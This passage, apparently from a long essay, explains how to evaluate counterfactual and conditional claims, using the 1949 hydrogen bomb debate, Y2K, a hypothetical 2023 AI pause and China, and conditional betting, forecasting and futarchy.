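The reason the condition never happened is easy to overlook, but it can be evidence about the claim. Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse if a heavy truck crosses it, and no truck ever does. If the town closed the bridge because inspectors had found cracks, the closure supports the warning, whereas a closure for a parade would be irrelevant. Similarly, a government's decision not to slow AI down is evidence about China only if officials based it on something they knew about China.

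### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

The best-known checklist for judging if–then claims whose condition never happened comes from *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria.

1. Clarity: say exactly what you are changing and what you think would follow. To apply this, write down the condition and the outcome with dates, and list what you are holding fixed.
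2. Logical consistency: the principles that connect the condition to the outcome must be compatible with each other and with the condition. To apply this, go through the background assumptions and ask whether each would still hold if the condition had come about.
3. Historical consistency: change as few well-established facts as possible. To apply this, look for the smallest realistic event that could have brought about the condition.
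4. Theoretical consistency: the connecting principles should fit well-established theories. To apply this, name the theory you rely on and ask whether your opponents accept it too.
5. Statistical consistency: the principles should also fit well-established statistics. To apply this, find out how often the outcome has followed in comparable cases.
6. Projectability: the principles should have consequences that we can observe in the real world. To apply this, work out what else would be true if they were correct, then look.

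The second criterion reveals mistakes that are otherwise hard to see. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railroads, the 19th-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly. One of his supporting arguments was that people would have invented the car engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a country able to invent cars that early would have invented railroads too. His objection defeats the supporting argument, but Fogel's conclusion could still be right for other reasons.

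People disagree more about the third criterion. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, asks what he would have eaten one morning if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have eaten bread, but if he hadn't gone shopping, there would have been no bread either. He recommends imagining that the oatmeal is gone and everything else is the same. Lebow considers such "surgical" changes unrealistic. If Richard Nixon had been president, he would probably have sent American forces to support the invasion of Cuba in 1961. If that had toppled Fidel Castro, there would have been no missile sites in Cuba for Nixon to bomb in 1962, even though it seems reasonable to suppose that he would have bombed them.

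Virmajoki's method is fine for identifying causes, but Lebow's is better for judging a policy, because the process by which a government adopts a policy always changes other things too.

Lebow also doubts that the fourth and fifth criteria are realistic, since scholars of international relations have no generally accepted theories and some of the statistics they use reflect ideology. He still thinks authors should state the theories they rely on, so that readers can judge them. Levy adds two useful requirements in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015). An author should consider how rivals would react, because their reactions may return history to its original course. The author should also compare the claim with competing claims about the same condition.

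### The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949

For about three months, "If the United States forgoes the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union will build it anyway" was a forecast whose condition could still be met. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion. Scientists expected it to be about 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs that had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The physicist Edward Teller, its leading advocate, and his allies argued that the Soviets were bound to succeed in time, and that an America without the bomb would be a second-class power at best.

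The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American program, put the question to its General Advisory Committee. The chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. On October 30, the eight members present all advised against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, though they gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. They also recommended making more atomic bombs, developing smaller ones for the battlefield, and testing "boosted" ones, which use a little fusion to make an atomic explosion more efficient.

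The members disagreed about how firm the commitment should be. Oppenheimer and five others thought nobody should ever produce a hydrogen bomb and that America could set an example by giving it up. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the president to announce that developing the weapon was wrong and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb and others would probably detect the test. If a country cheated, America could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

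President Truman rejected this advice and announced on January 31, 1950, that America would continue work on the hydrogen bomb, so the condition was never met. People usually judge whether he was right by the tests that followed.

| Date | Country | What it tested | Energy released (megatons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | US | "Mike", the first full hydrogen bomb design | 10 |
| November 1952 | US | "King", a very large atomic bomb with no fusion | 0.5 |
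| August 12, 1953 | USSR | the "Layer Cake", a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion | about 0.4 |
| March 1, 1954 | US | "Bravo", a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry | 15 |
| November 1955 | USSR | its first full hydrogen bomb | a few |

How far the Soviets lagged behind the United States depends on which Soviet test you count. The conventional account compares Mike with the Layer Cake and puts the Soviets barely 10 months behind. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) points out that the Soviets first tested a design corresponding to Mike three years after Mike. The longer interval is the right one here because the dispute was over bombs of almost unlimited size, and the Layer Cake was slightly less powerful than King, a pure fission bomb.

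### Herbert York's reconstruction

The fullest attempt to work out what would have happened is Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). York was the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which designed hydrogen bombs, and later became an advocate of arms control. He assumed that America would have followed all of the committee's advice, including the advice to improve its atomic bombs, and that the Soviets would have ignored America's restraint. In both of his alternative histories, the Soviets test the Layer Cake in August 1953, as they did in reality, and America responds with a crash program of its own.

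York then estimated how long the crash program would take. In reality, nearly three years passed between Truman's decision and the Mike test. The same interval starting in August 1953 would end in about April 1956. He thought America could have finished as early as September 1955, because by 1953 it would have had better computers and the results of its boosted bomb tests.

In what York called the worst plausible world, the Soviets test their full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they did in reality. America is then between two months ahead and five months behind. York thought such a gap would hardly matter, since it usually takes several years to get from a first test to a large stock of weapons, and America could produce weapons faster. In the meantime, America would have had its large stock of atomic bombs, including some as powerful as King.

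York thought a different outcome was more likely. He believed the Soviets had learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed, and perhaps from its fallout something about how that design worked. Without Mike, he thought, they probably would not have tested a full hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958, well after the Americans. He called the common belief that the committee's advice would have led to disaster "almost surely wrong".

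### Would the Soviets have built it anyway?

York wrote before the Soviet archives opened. The archives show that Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb was under way before Truman decided to pursue one. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy who had worked on the American atomic bomb, gave Moscow a detailed description of an early American hydrogen bomb design. On June 10 the Soviet government ordered its weapons laboratory to find out whether such a bomb was feasible, according to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. A new group of theorists, including the young Andrei Sakharov, joined the work that month.

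This is weaker support for the claim than it looks. A Soviet Union determined to build the bomb would almost certainly have had a program by 1950, but a Soviet Union willing to stop if America stopped might have had one too, since America hadn't stopped. Suppose you begin by thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely. You then judge that there was a 95% chance of a program by 1950 in the first case and a 60% chance in the second. Learning that there was a program should raise your confidence that the Soviets would have gone ahead regardless from 50% to only 61%:

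0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.61

The numbers are made up, but they show why knowing that a rival has a program isn't enough to determine what it would do if you held back.

Soviet leaders gave the order because, Goncharov found, they read Fuchs's documents as direct evidence that America might be about to make great progress. York notes that American work on the hydrogen bomb had never had a high priority. Since Stalin's government mistook a small program for a big one, it would probably also have suspected that a public renunciation concealed a secret program, especially since America would have kept testing boosted bombs that used some of the same physics.

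Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen any American decision to give up the weapon, temporarily or permanently, as either a trick or stupidity. Either way, he thought, they would have avoided the trap and taken advantage of the mistake.

Sakharov's testimony deserves a lot of weight because he knew the people who ran the program and had no obvious motive to defend Teller, with whom he disagreed about nuclear testing and missile defense. But he didn't know Stalin's mind, since he was a physicist in his twenties when Truman decided, and he was writing more than 30 years later. According to Drell, in *Andrei Sakharov and the Nuclear Danger*, Sakharov also wrote that when he joined the work in 1948 he "had no doubts" that a Soviet superweapon was vital to his country and to the balance of power.

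Sakharov did think that restraint could sometimes work. In his last interview before his death in 1989, he proposed that the Soviet Union permanently stop nuclear tests without waiting for the West. Drell reports that he was convinced this would make it politically necessary for Western countries to respond. So his doubts about 1950 seem to have been about Stalin's government, which had no voters or free press to push it to reciprocate.

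This evidence makes it very likely that the Soviets would have kept working after an American renunciation. It is much less clear when they would have succeeded. In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the historian Gennady Gorelik sets out three explanations of how, in the spring of 1954, Soviet physicists arrived at the design of their 1955 bomb.

- Goncharov thinks they went back to Fuchs's report of 1948 after seeing how much more powerful Bravo was than the Layer Cake. If he is right, American restraint would have delayed them, because there would have been no Bravo.
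- Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, thinks a spy gave them another hint in 1954. In that case restraint would also have delayed them, since there would have been no finished American design to steal.
- Gorelik thinks Sakharov had the idea himself, after both existing Soviet designs had reached a dead end. If so, the Soviets might have tested their bomb in 1955 whatever America did.

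No document establishes which explanation is correct. York's "most probable" world requires one of the first two explanations or something like them, while his "worst plausible" world is consistent with the third. He may therefore have been too confident that there would have been a delay, but his argument that America would have been safe doesn't depend on a delay.

### Would America have been worse off?

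The advisory committee accepted from the start that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb. It argued that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them" and that America could answer an attack with atomic bombs. So proving that the Soviets would have built the hydrogen bomb anyway doesn't refute the committee. Its critics also had to show that America would be in serious danger if it held back and the Soviets built one, which depends on largely different evidence.

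| Evidence | The Soviets would have built it anyway | America would have been worse off |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet order of June 1948 | supports it somewhat | no bearing |
| Soviet leaders' reading of Fuchs's documents | supports it | no bearing |
| Sakharov's memoirs | support it strongly | little bearing |
| The origin of the 1955 design | affects only the date | matters if it gave the Soviets a long lead |
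| America's atomic bombs, including King | no bearing | counts against it |
| The years needed to turn a test into a stock of weapons | no bearing | counts against it |

Suppose there was a 90% chance that the Soviets would go ahead, and a 20% chance that doing so would put America in serious danger. The chance of serious danger from that source would then be 18%. That is much lower than 90%, though it might still have been too high for a president to accept.

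York's argument that restraint would have been safe has weaknesses that better Soviet records couldn't fix. He judges safety mainly by whether America could have retaliated. But even if having the only hydrogen bomb gave Soviet leaders no real military advantage, they might have taken more risks, over Berlin for example, and American allies might have lost confidence. York also assumes that America would have held off until August 1953. The Korean War began in June 1950, less than five months after Truman's announcement, and might well have persuaded Truman to start the program then. Levy has this kind of reaction in mind when he warns that history may return to its original course. An earlier start would have made restraint less dangerous, but also less likely to achieve anything.

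York's two worlds don't test Fermi and Rabi's proposal either, because in both America gives up the bomb alone. Sakharov's remark is also mainly about America renouncing the bomb. Stalin might have refused the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed, or signed it and cheated, but then America would have had a reason to start its own program as soon as it detected a test. York also thought there was some chance, well below even, of delaying the bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could agree to limit it. He considered that chance worth a small risk.

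### Two cases in which a side did stop

Cases in which America did hold back are better evidence than any reconstruction of what would have happened, provided they are similar enough. Two come from its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and the first is a pause in nuclear testing. In the fall of 1958, America, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban, though none had signed anything that bound it to continue the pause. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared America free to resume, but it did not do so then. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviets resumed on September 1, 1961, with a large series of tests that they must have been preparing for months. America resumed underground tests two weeks later, and in October the Soviets set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons.

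The moratorium counts against the rule that Moscow would always exploit American restraint, because the Soviets stopped testing for nearly three years. It also shows that they could secretly prepare to resume when it suited them. America lost some time but kept its larger arsenal, and in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. The case resembles Fermi and Rabi's proposal more than Oppenheimer's, since both sides stopped and each could detect most of the other's tests. It differs from both proposals because each side already had the hydrogen bomb by 1958.

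The American decision to give up biological weapons is closer to what Oppenheimer wanted. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up and keep only defensive research, without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its program into the largest ever. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program had continued. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run it, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. He joined the program several years after 1969, so he is a better witness to what its staff thought than to why Soviet leaders expanded it. Still, the staff's disbelief is what Sakharov would have predicted.

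"If America stops, the Soviets will go on anyway" was therefore true of biological weapons. But there is little sign that America was worse off, though that might have been very different if there had been a war. America kept its nuclear weapons, which could deter a biological attack, and the Soviets never used their biological weapons in a war. The best-documented harm was to Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

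Ease of detection probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, but a laboratory that makes anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines, and the 1972 treaty provided no inspectors. Of the two promises, the Soviets broke only the one that others couldn't check. This explanation is plausible, though two cases can't prove a rule, and the leaders and weapons also differed. It suggests that anyone who cites either case in the dispute over AI should first say whether outsiders could detect a forbidden training run.

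### The year-2000 bug and warnings that people heed

Sometimes the condition never happens because people took the claim seriously. In the 1990s many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that if nobody repaired them, banks, power grids and other systems could fail. The United States alone spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none would have happened anyway.

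The mechanism was unusually easy to test because engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired computer. Many programs did give wrong answers, which supports the claim that there would have been errors. This is much weaker support for the claim that society would have broken down, which also depends on how many errors would have occurred at once and how fast people could have fixed them. Lebow reports that New York City used the occasion to test how well its agencies would cope with a complex emergency, although officials were confident that there would be no such breakdowns.

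Countries that prepared little are the closest thing to a comparison group. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than America or Britain, yet they had few serious failures. If neglect were catastrophic, we would expect at least some catastrophes there, so their experience counts heavily against the most frightening predictions.

This evidence counts less against milder claims. Russia relied less on computers than America did, so the same neglect was less dangerous there. Both countries also used foreign software that its makers had already repaired, and latecomers could copy solutions that engineers elsewhere had worked out. Their experience is therefore good evidence about what happens if one country does little while others do a lot, but poor evidence about what would have happened if nobody had done anything. Similarly, if one unvaccinated child stays healthy in a vaccinated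 school, that doesn't show that the school didn't need vaccines. Comparing similar companies in one country, some of which made repairs and some of which didn't, would remove the difference in reliance on computers but not the benefit from other people's repairs.

The same problem would affect any comparison of AI companies. If a careless company avoids a disaster, that may be because it copied safety methods from careful ones.

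### If America had paused in 2023

Critics of a slowdown can now claim that China would lead today if America had taken the six-month pause requested in the 2023 open letter. This claim needs much more detail and support to meet Tetlock and Belkin's criteria. The first criterion requires a clearly specified condition and outcome. The condition could be that every American company stopped training models more powerful than GPT-4 from April through September 2023, while Chinese companies continued. The outcome could be that a Chinese company would have the most capable model in the world in December 2026.

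The claim is weakest on logical consistency. Its supporters often explain China's rapid progress by saying that Chinese companies copy American models, but a pause would have left those companies nothing more powerful than GPT-4 to copy. As with Fogel's cars, the principle used to support the claim undermines its scenario. Supporters can avoid this problem by arguing that Chinese companies would have advanced just as fast without copying, but then they can no longer rely on the copying explanation.

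The third criterion requires a realistic way for the pause to come about. If the companies had agreed to pause, they would probably have gone on building data centers and doing research, since the letter asked them to stop only the largest training runs. If the US government had ordered the pause out of concern about AI, it would have been very unlikely to make it easier for China to buy chips. It had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. In either case, Chinese companies would have ended the pause with much less computing power than their rivals.

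The size of America's lead in 2023 also matters. GPT-4 came out in March of that year, and the Chinese company Baidu said in October that its Ernie 4.0 was just as good. Baidu had reason to exaggerate, so this is about the earliest that a Chinese company could have caught up. By then the six-month pause would have been over. To lead today, China would have had to overtake America later, either because the pause had a lasting effect or for an unrelated reason.

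The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones at the end of 2026. If Chinese progress owed nothing to American models, and the American companies never made up any lost time, a six-month pause would have shortened today's lead by six months. If some of that progress did depend on new American models, the pause would have slowed Chinese companies too:

lead after a pause = actual lead − 6 months × (1 − share of Chinese progress that depends on American models)

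No one knows the share, and estimates of the lead vary, so the table uses several possible values. A negative number means China would be ahead.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American models | If the actual lead is 4 months | If the actual lead is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2 months | 2 months |
| half | 1 month | 5 months |
| all | 4 months | 8 months |

China leads in only one of the six cases, the one with the shorter lead and complete independence. The calculation also favors the claim, because companies that had kept buying chips and doing research during a pause would probably have recovered some of the lost time afterwards. It could understate the case for the claim if the pause had permanently driven investors or engineers away from American AI, but a supporter would need evidence of that.

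The chip gap offers some evidence of how much Chinese companies rely on American models, but it doesn't settle the question. Parrack and Alexander estimate that America's roughly ninefold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about one to two years. The actual lead is shorter, so Chinese companies must be making up for their lack of chips, whether by using them more efficiently or by learning from American models. If they are using chips more efficiently, they would have slowed less during a pause. The shortage is also no longer due entirely to American restrictions, since China has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips.

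The sixth criterion suggests a better test. If Chinese companies mainly follow American ones, a Chinese equivalent should appear some months after each major American advance, and rarely before it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, which came four months after OpenAI's o1, fits this pattern. If the Chinese companies were independent and only a few months behind overall, they should sometimes have been first with an advance of that size. A list of the major advances since 2023, with dates for both countries, would be better evidence about the claim than opinions are.

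There is much less to say about the fourth and fifth criteria. Economists have no agreed theory of how long a lead in AI lasts, and history offers few comparable pauses. America kept its lead despite the nuclear test moratorium, but a country that stops testing still has its arsenal, while an AI model soon becomes outdated.

Forecasters can at least check how much they think a pause would have changed. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, tried this with other turning points. They interviewed 15 experts on relations between America and China, sorted the views they found into four schools of thought, and estimated the probability that each school would give to five possible futures. Then they imagined changes to four past events and estimated again, and the probabilities mostly changed little. Among those most worried about China, the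 estimated chance that it would lash out militarily within 10 years fell only from 39% to 32% when the researchers assumed that America had consistently pressed Taiwan to strengthen its defenses. The researchers inferred these figures from what the experts had said and written, so they show what the experts' beliefs implied rather than what would have happened.

Someone who thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have been decisive could write down the chance that China will lead in 2030 as things stand and the chance if there had been a pause. If the two numbers are close, then by their own estimates the pause would have mattered less than they say.

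Levy advises comparing competing claims. The evidence fairly clearly favors "If America had paused for six months in 2023, it would still lead today, but by less" over "China would now lead". The first claim gives some support to Eric Schmidt's original objection that a pause would benefit China, since a shorter American lead benefits China. But Schmidt said that a pause would *simply* benefit China, which is a claim about the whole effect. To judge that, we would also have to know what the labs would have done with the six months.

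## Forecasts, bets and promises with conditions

An if–then claim is much easier to judge if its author committed to it before anyone knew whether the condition would be met, and in a form others can score. The author can do this by betting on the claim or publishing a probability for it. If the claim is about what the author will do, it is a promise, and others can ask for terms that let them check it.

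### Bets that are void if the condition fails

Suppose a supporter of the halt version thinks a Chinese lead has a 70% chance if every American company halts, and a critic thinks the chance is lower. They can bet on it, with the supporter staking $70 and the critic $30:

- If there is a halt and a Chinese company leads at the end of 2028, the supporter wins the critic's $30.
- If there is a halt and no Chinese company leads, the critic wins the supporter's $70.
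- If there is no halt, the bet is void and both get their money back.

These results match the three values in de Finetti's truth table. Because of the refund, the two people can accept the same odds even if one thinks a halt has a 1% chance and the other thinks 50%.

In *Betting on conditionals*, Mary bets Peter one euro that if a chip drawn at random is square, it is black. Three in seven chips are square and black, one in seven is square but not black, and the rest aren't square. Mary is three times as likely to win as to lose, so she could fairly stake three euros against Peter's one. Someone who counted the cases where the chip isn't square as losses would give her only a 43% chance of winning and think her even-money bet was a bad one. Most participants in the experiment avoided this mistake and called the bet void in those cases.

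However, a bet that will probably be void attracts little money. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, pays $1 if there is a halt and China leads afterward, and refunds your 50 cents if there is no halt. If you think China has an 80% chance of leading after a halt, you expect a 60% return if there is one. But if a halt has only a 5% chance, your overall expected return is 3%. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article about a site where people bet with play money, points out that a savings account paying 4% would be a better use of the money. The odds on bets with unlikely conditions can therefore stay wrong for a long time. Paying interest on the stakes helps, as does refunding them as soon as the condition expires, which for the halt bet could be January 1, 2027.

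### Forecasting the outcome with and without the condition

Forecasters can also commit to a claim without staking money. The forecasting site Metaculus asks for two probabilities, one for the outcome if the condition is met and one if it isn't. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (Metaculus, 2023) gives the example of whether the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave this a 56% chance if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true.

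The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of a Chinese lead after a halt would score 0.09 if China led and 0.49 if it did not. If there were no halt, the forecast would be void and get no score. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but a long series can reveal it even if many of the forecasts are void. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament of about 60 conditional questions over 14 months.

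Asking for both probabilities also allows a check that doesn't have to wait for events, because the two must fit with the forecaster's other beliefs:

P(Chinese lead) = P(halt) × P(Chinese lead, given halt) + P(no halt) × P(Chinese lead, given no halt)

Someone might think that a halt has a 5% chance of happening, and that China has a 70% chance of leading if there is a halt and a 20% chance if there isn't. They should then put China's overall chance of leading at 22.5%. If they have said elsewhere that this chance is 40%, at least one of their four numbers is wrong.

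### Forecasts about the 2020 election

In 2020 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Hypermind to forecast five American indicators twice, once assuming Donald Trump won the election and once assuming he didn't. Trump lost, so nobody can score the forecasts that assumed he won. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, by an Open Philanthropy employee, graded the other forecasts against the figures for 2022. Each grade compares the probability forecasters gave to the true value with the probability it would have had if they had treated every possible answer as equally likely, so a number above 1 in the table is better than chance.

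| Indicator | Probability of the true value, compared with chance | Forecast and result |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index | 7.4 times | close to the middle of the forecast |
| GDP | 2.7 times | somewhat higher than expected |
| Rank in the World Happiness Report | 0.5 times | expected 17th to 20th, came 15th |
| Share of people of prime working age with jobs | 0.2 times | about 4 percentage points higher than expected |
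| Covid deaths | 0 | expected 100,000 to 300,000, actual figure 750,000 |

Only two of the five forecasts beat chance. The author guesses that those two were easier because forecasters could extrapolate a trend or copy the prices of financial contracts. Neither method would help much in predicting the effects of a halt in AI development.

Anyone choosing between two policies cares most about the difference between the two forecasts, and here the differences were small. The largest difference for 2022 was in Covid deaths, at about 9% of the range of answers forecasters could give. For GDP it was 0.3%. The employee suggests treating a difference as noise if it is smaller than the forecasters' typical error. By that test we can learn little from the forecasts, because the error was about twice the difference for the happiness ranking and about 13 times the difference for Covid deaths.

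This test is too strict when the same mistake affects both forecasts, because the difference between them can still be accurate. Forecasters underestimated Covid deaths largely because they didn't foresee new variants, which would have spread under either president. They could still have been right about the difference in deaths between the two presidencies, but we can't tell from the results because only one presidency happened.

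Some conditions make a big difference to forecasts. In 2023 Metaculus users gave a 37% chance that the US would restrict computing power before 2050 if AI reached a high level by 2040, compared with 22% if it didn't.

### Why a good forecast can be bad advice

Even if both forecasts are accurate, the difference between them may not be the effect of the policy. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a warning incident, such as a swarm of AI agents shutting down a country's banks for a day. Governments pause AI development in 50% of cases after an incident, but in only 5% of cases otherwise. A pause always reduces the risk of a catastrophe. After an incident, it cuts the risk from 50% to 30%, and if there has been no incident, it cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. In 1,000 equally likely futures, we would expect:

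| | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, then a pause | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Incident, no pause | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| No incident, pause | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| No incident, no pause | 760 | 76 | 10% |

There are 140 futures with a pause, and 32 of them end in catastrophe, which is 23%. Of the 860 futures without a pause, 126 end in catastrophe, which is 15%. Well-informed forecasters should therefore say that a catastrophe is more likely if governments pause, and a newspaper could report that experts expect a pause to make things worse. But imposing a pause in every future would make things better:

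risk if governments always pause = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

risk if governments never pause = 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

The forecasts misleadingly make a pause look harmful because most pauses happen in futures that were already dangerous. An incident has occurred in 71% of the futures with a pause, but in only 12% of those without one. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home, but that doesn't mean hospitals are bad for the sick.

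*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, distinguishes observing a condition from bringing it about. Statisticians write the probability of A as P(A|B) if you observe B, and as P(A|do(B)) if you make B happen. Conditional bets and forecasts give the first probability, but decision makers usually need the second.

The same problem affects evidence from past policies. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 1995) points out that governments set taxes in response to the state of the economy. Comparing years when taxes rose with years when they fell therefore mixes the effect of the taxes with the effect of whatever led the government to change them.

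A decision can also reveal something about the people who make it. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* discusses a 2022 betting market on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The odds implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. The obvious explanation is that a no-fly zone could lead to fighting between NATO and Russian planes. But bettors may also have thought that leaders willing to declare one would take other risks. The odds don't show how much of the difference came from each.

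### Estimating the effect of acting

The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters about the shared cause too, so that they make four forecasts instead of two, one for each row of the table above. They would then say that a pause cuts the risk from 50% to 30% after an incident and from 10% to 5% otherwise, which is good advice whether or not an incident happens.

This works only if the question writer knows the shared causes. If officials have secret intelligence that AI agents are getting out of control, they may pause without any public incident, and the forecasts for "no incident" will again make pausing look too dangerous. Holding fixed something that the policy changes is also a mistake. Suppose a pause that began early enough would halve the chance of an incident from 20% to 10%. The risk with a pause would then be 7.5%, but an analyst who kept the chance of an incident at 20% would still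 put the risk at 10% and miss part of the benefit.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government in which conditional betting markets choose between policies. A hidden cause can distort the odds even when the market itself makes the decision, as Dynomight shows with an example about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. People bet on whether each coin would land heads, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price, and all bets on the other coin are void. If people will learn which kind of coin B is before betting ends, it makes sense to pay much more than 59 cents for a contract that pays $1 if B lands heads. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it, and you will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, and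 you will get your money back.

A Manifold user ran this experiment, and bettors soon pushed coin B up to about 90%. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the result but says it happens only when new information arrives between the bets and the decision. He therefore recommends announcing decisions just before making them, letting people with the decision makers' information bet, and including "wait and decide later" as an option.

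Hanson's advice would fix the pause example if all the important information were public. Forecasters asked after an incident, just before governments decided, would correctly say 30% with a pause and 50% without one. But Hanson's title understates the problem for AI. A government's best reasons for a pause may be classified, and the officials and company employees who know them are unlikely to get permission to bet.

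Making the decision at random prevents any hidden cause from influencing it. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, all bets are void and the government decides as it likes. If it lands on 20, the bets count and the government tosses a coin to decide whether to pause. In the example, a pause would then be equally likely whether or not there had been an incident, so accurate bettors would put the risk at 10% with a pause and 18% without one.

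No government would decide at random whether to halt its AI industry. Even if one did, 97.5% of bets on what would follow a pause would be void, so few people would bother making them. Random selection is more useful for smaller, frequent decisions. A regulator could randomly choose which of 40 new models must undergo an extra month of testing, then compare them with the rest. The comparison would provide good evidence about the cost of testing, but not about China's response to a national halt.

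Chance can sometimes replace deliberate randomness. Hanson has suggested bets on an election that count only if the vote is very close, because luck then practically decides the winner. Bets on a pause could count only if the law passed or failed by a vote or two. But a law that barely passes may be enforced less strictly and last less long than one with broad support, so the result might not apply to a popular pause.

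Forecasters can also practice in simulated worlds where both branches happen. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a program on counterfactual forecasts because, as IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains, the lessons people draw from a failure often depend on claims about what would have worked instead. History can't be rerun to check those claims, but a simulation can. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested 24 AI models on questions about three simulations, including questions about what would follow from a deliberate change. The benchmark has used Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can run the game from the same point with and without the change, so they can score a forecast that would be void in real life.

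Such scores measure how well models reason about interventions in games, but not whether a simulated China behaves like the real one. Lee and colleagues found that the scores correlated at 0.86 with general measures of the models' ability. A high score may therefore show mainly that a model is capable, which other tests could have established, and it isn't evidence of special knowledge of AI policy.

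### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can make itself false. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever a forecaster puts the chance of a Covid wave above 50%, and distancing always prevents a wave that would otherwise happen. A forecast of 90% then leads to no wave, and a forecast of 10% leads to one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this example to show that sometimes no forecast can be right.

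Conditional forecasts solve the problem. A forecaster can predict few cases with distancing and many without it, and both statements stay true whatever officials do. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the officials' decision, which Boeken and colleagues admit can be hard to justify in practice. If a famous forecaster announced that China would probably lead after an American halt, Beijing might invest more in AI to make sure of it. The forecast would then raise the chance that China would lead if America did halt.

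The forecaster may also have a reason to lie. Suppose traffic jams on Route A are much harder to predict than those on Route B. A forecaster who is paid for accuracy can predict a terrible jam on Route A, so that everyone takes Route B. The forecast for Route B will be accurate, and nobody will find out that the one for Route A was false.

In another example from the paper, one policy has a 50% chance of success, another has a 25% chance, and the government chooses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster says 50% and 25%, the government picks the better policy, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. A dishonest forecaster says 20% and 25%, so the government picks the worse policy. The expected score then improves to about 0.19, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than a coin toss. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*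 (2012) attributes the difficulty to the fact that only one decision will be made, so events can test only one of the forecasts.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule rewards honesty in every situation like this, then describe two workarounds. One is to reward forecasters mainly for good results, with a small bonus for accuracy. In the example, the government could award 1 point for success plus 0.2 × (1 − the Brier score). The honest forecaster would then expect 0.65 points and the dishonest one 0.41.

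For this to work, the bonus has to be smaller than the gap between the policies' chances of success, so the government needs some idea of that gap beforehand. The payment also gives forecasters no reason to be honest about the policy the government rejects. A forecaster who gave the two policies 50% and 10% chances of success would earn as much as one who gave them 50% and 25%. The government would learn which policy was better, but not by how much.

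The other method removes the reward for choosing an easy question. The expected Brier score has two parts:

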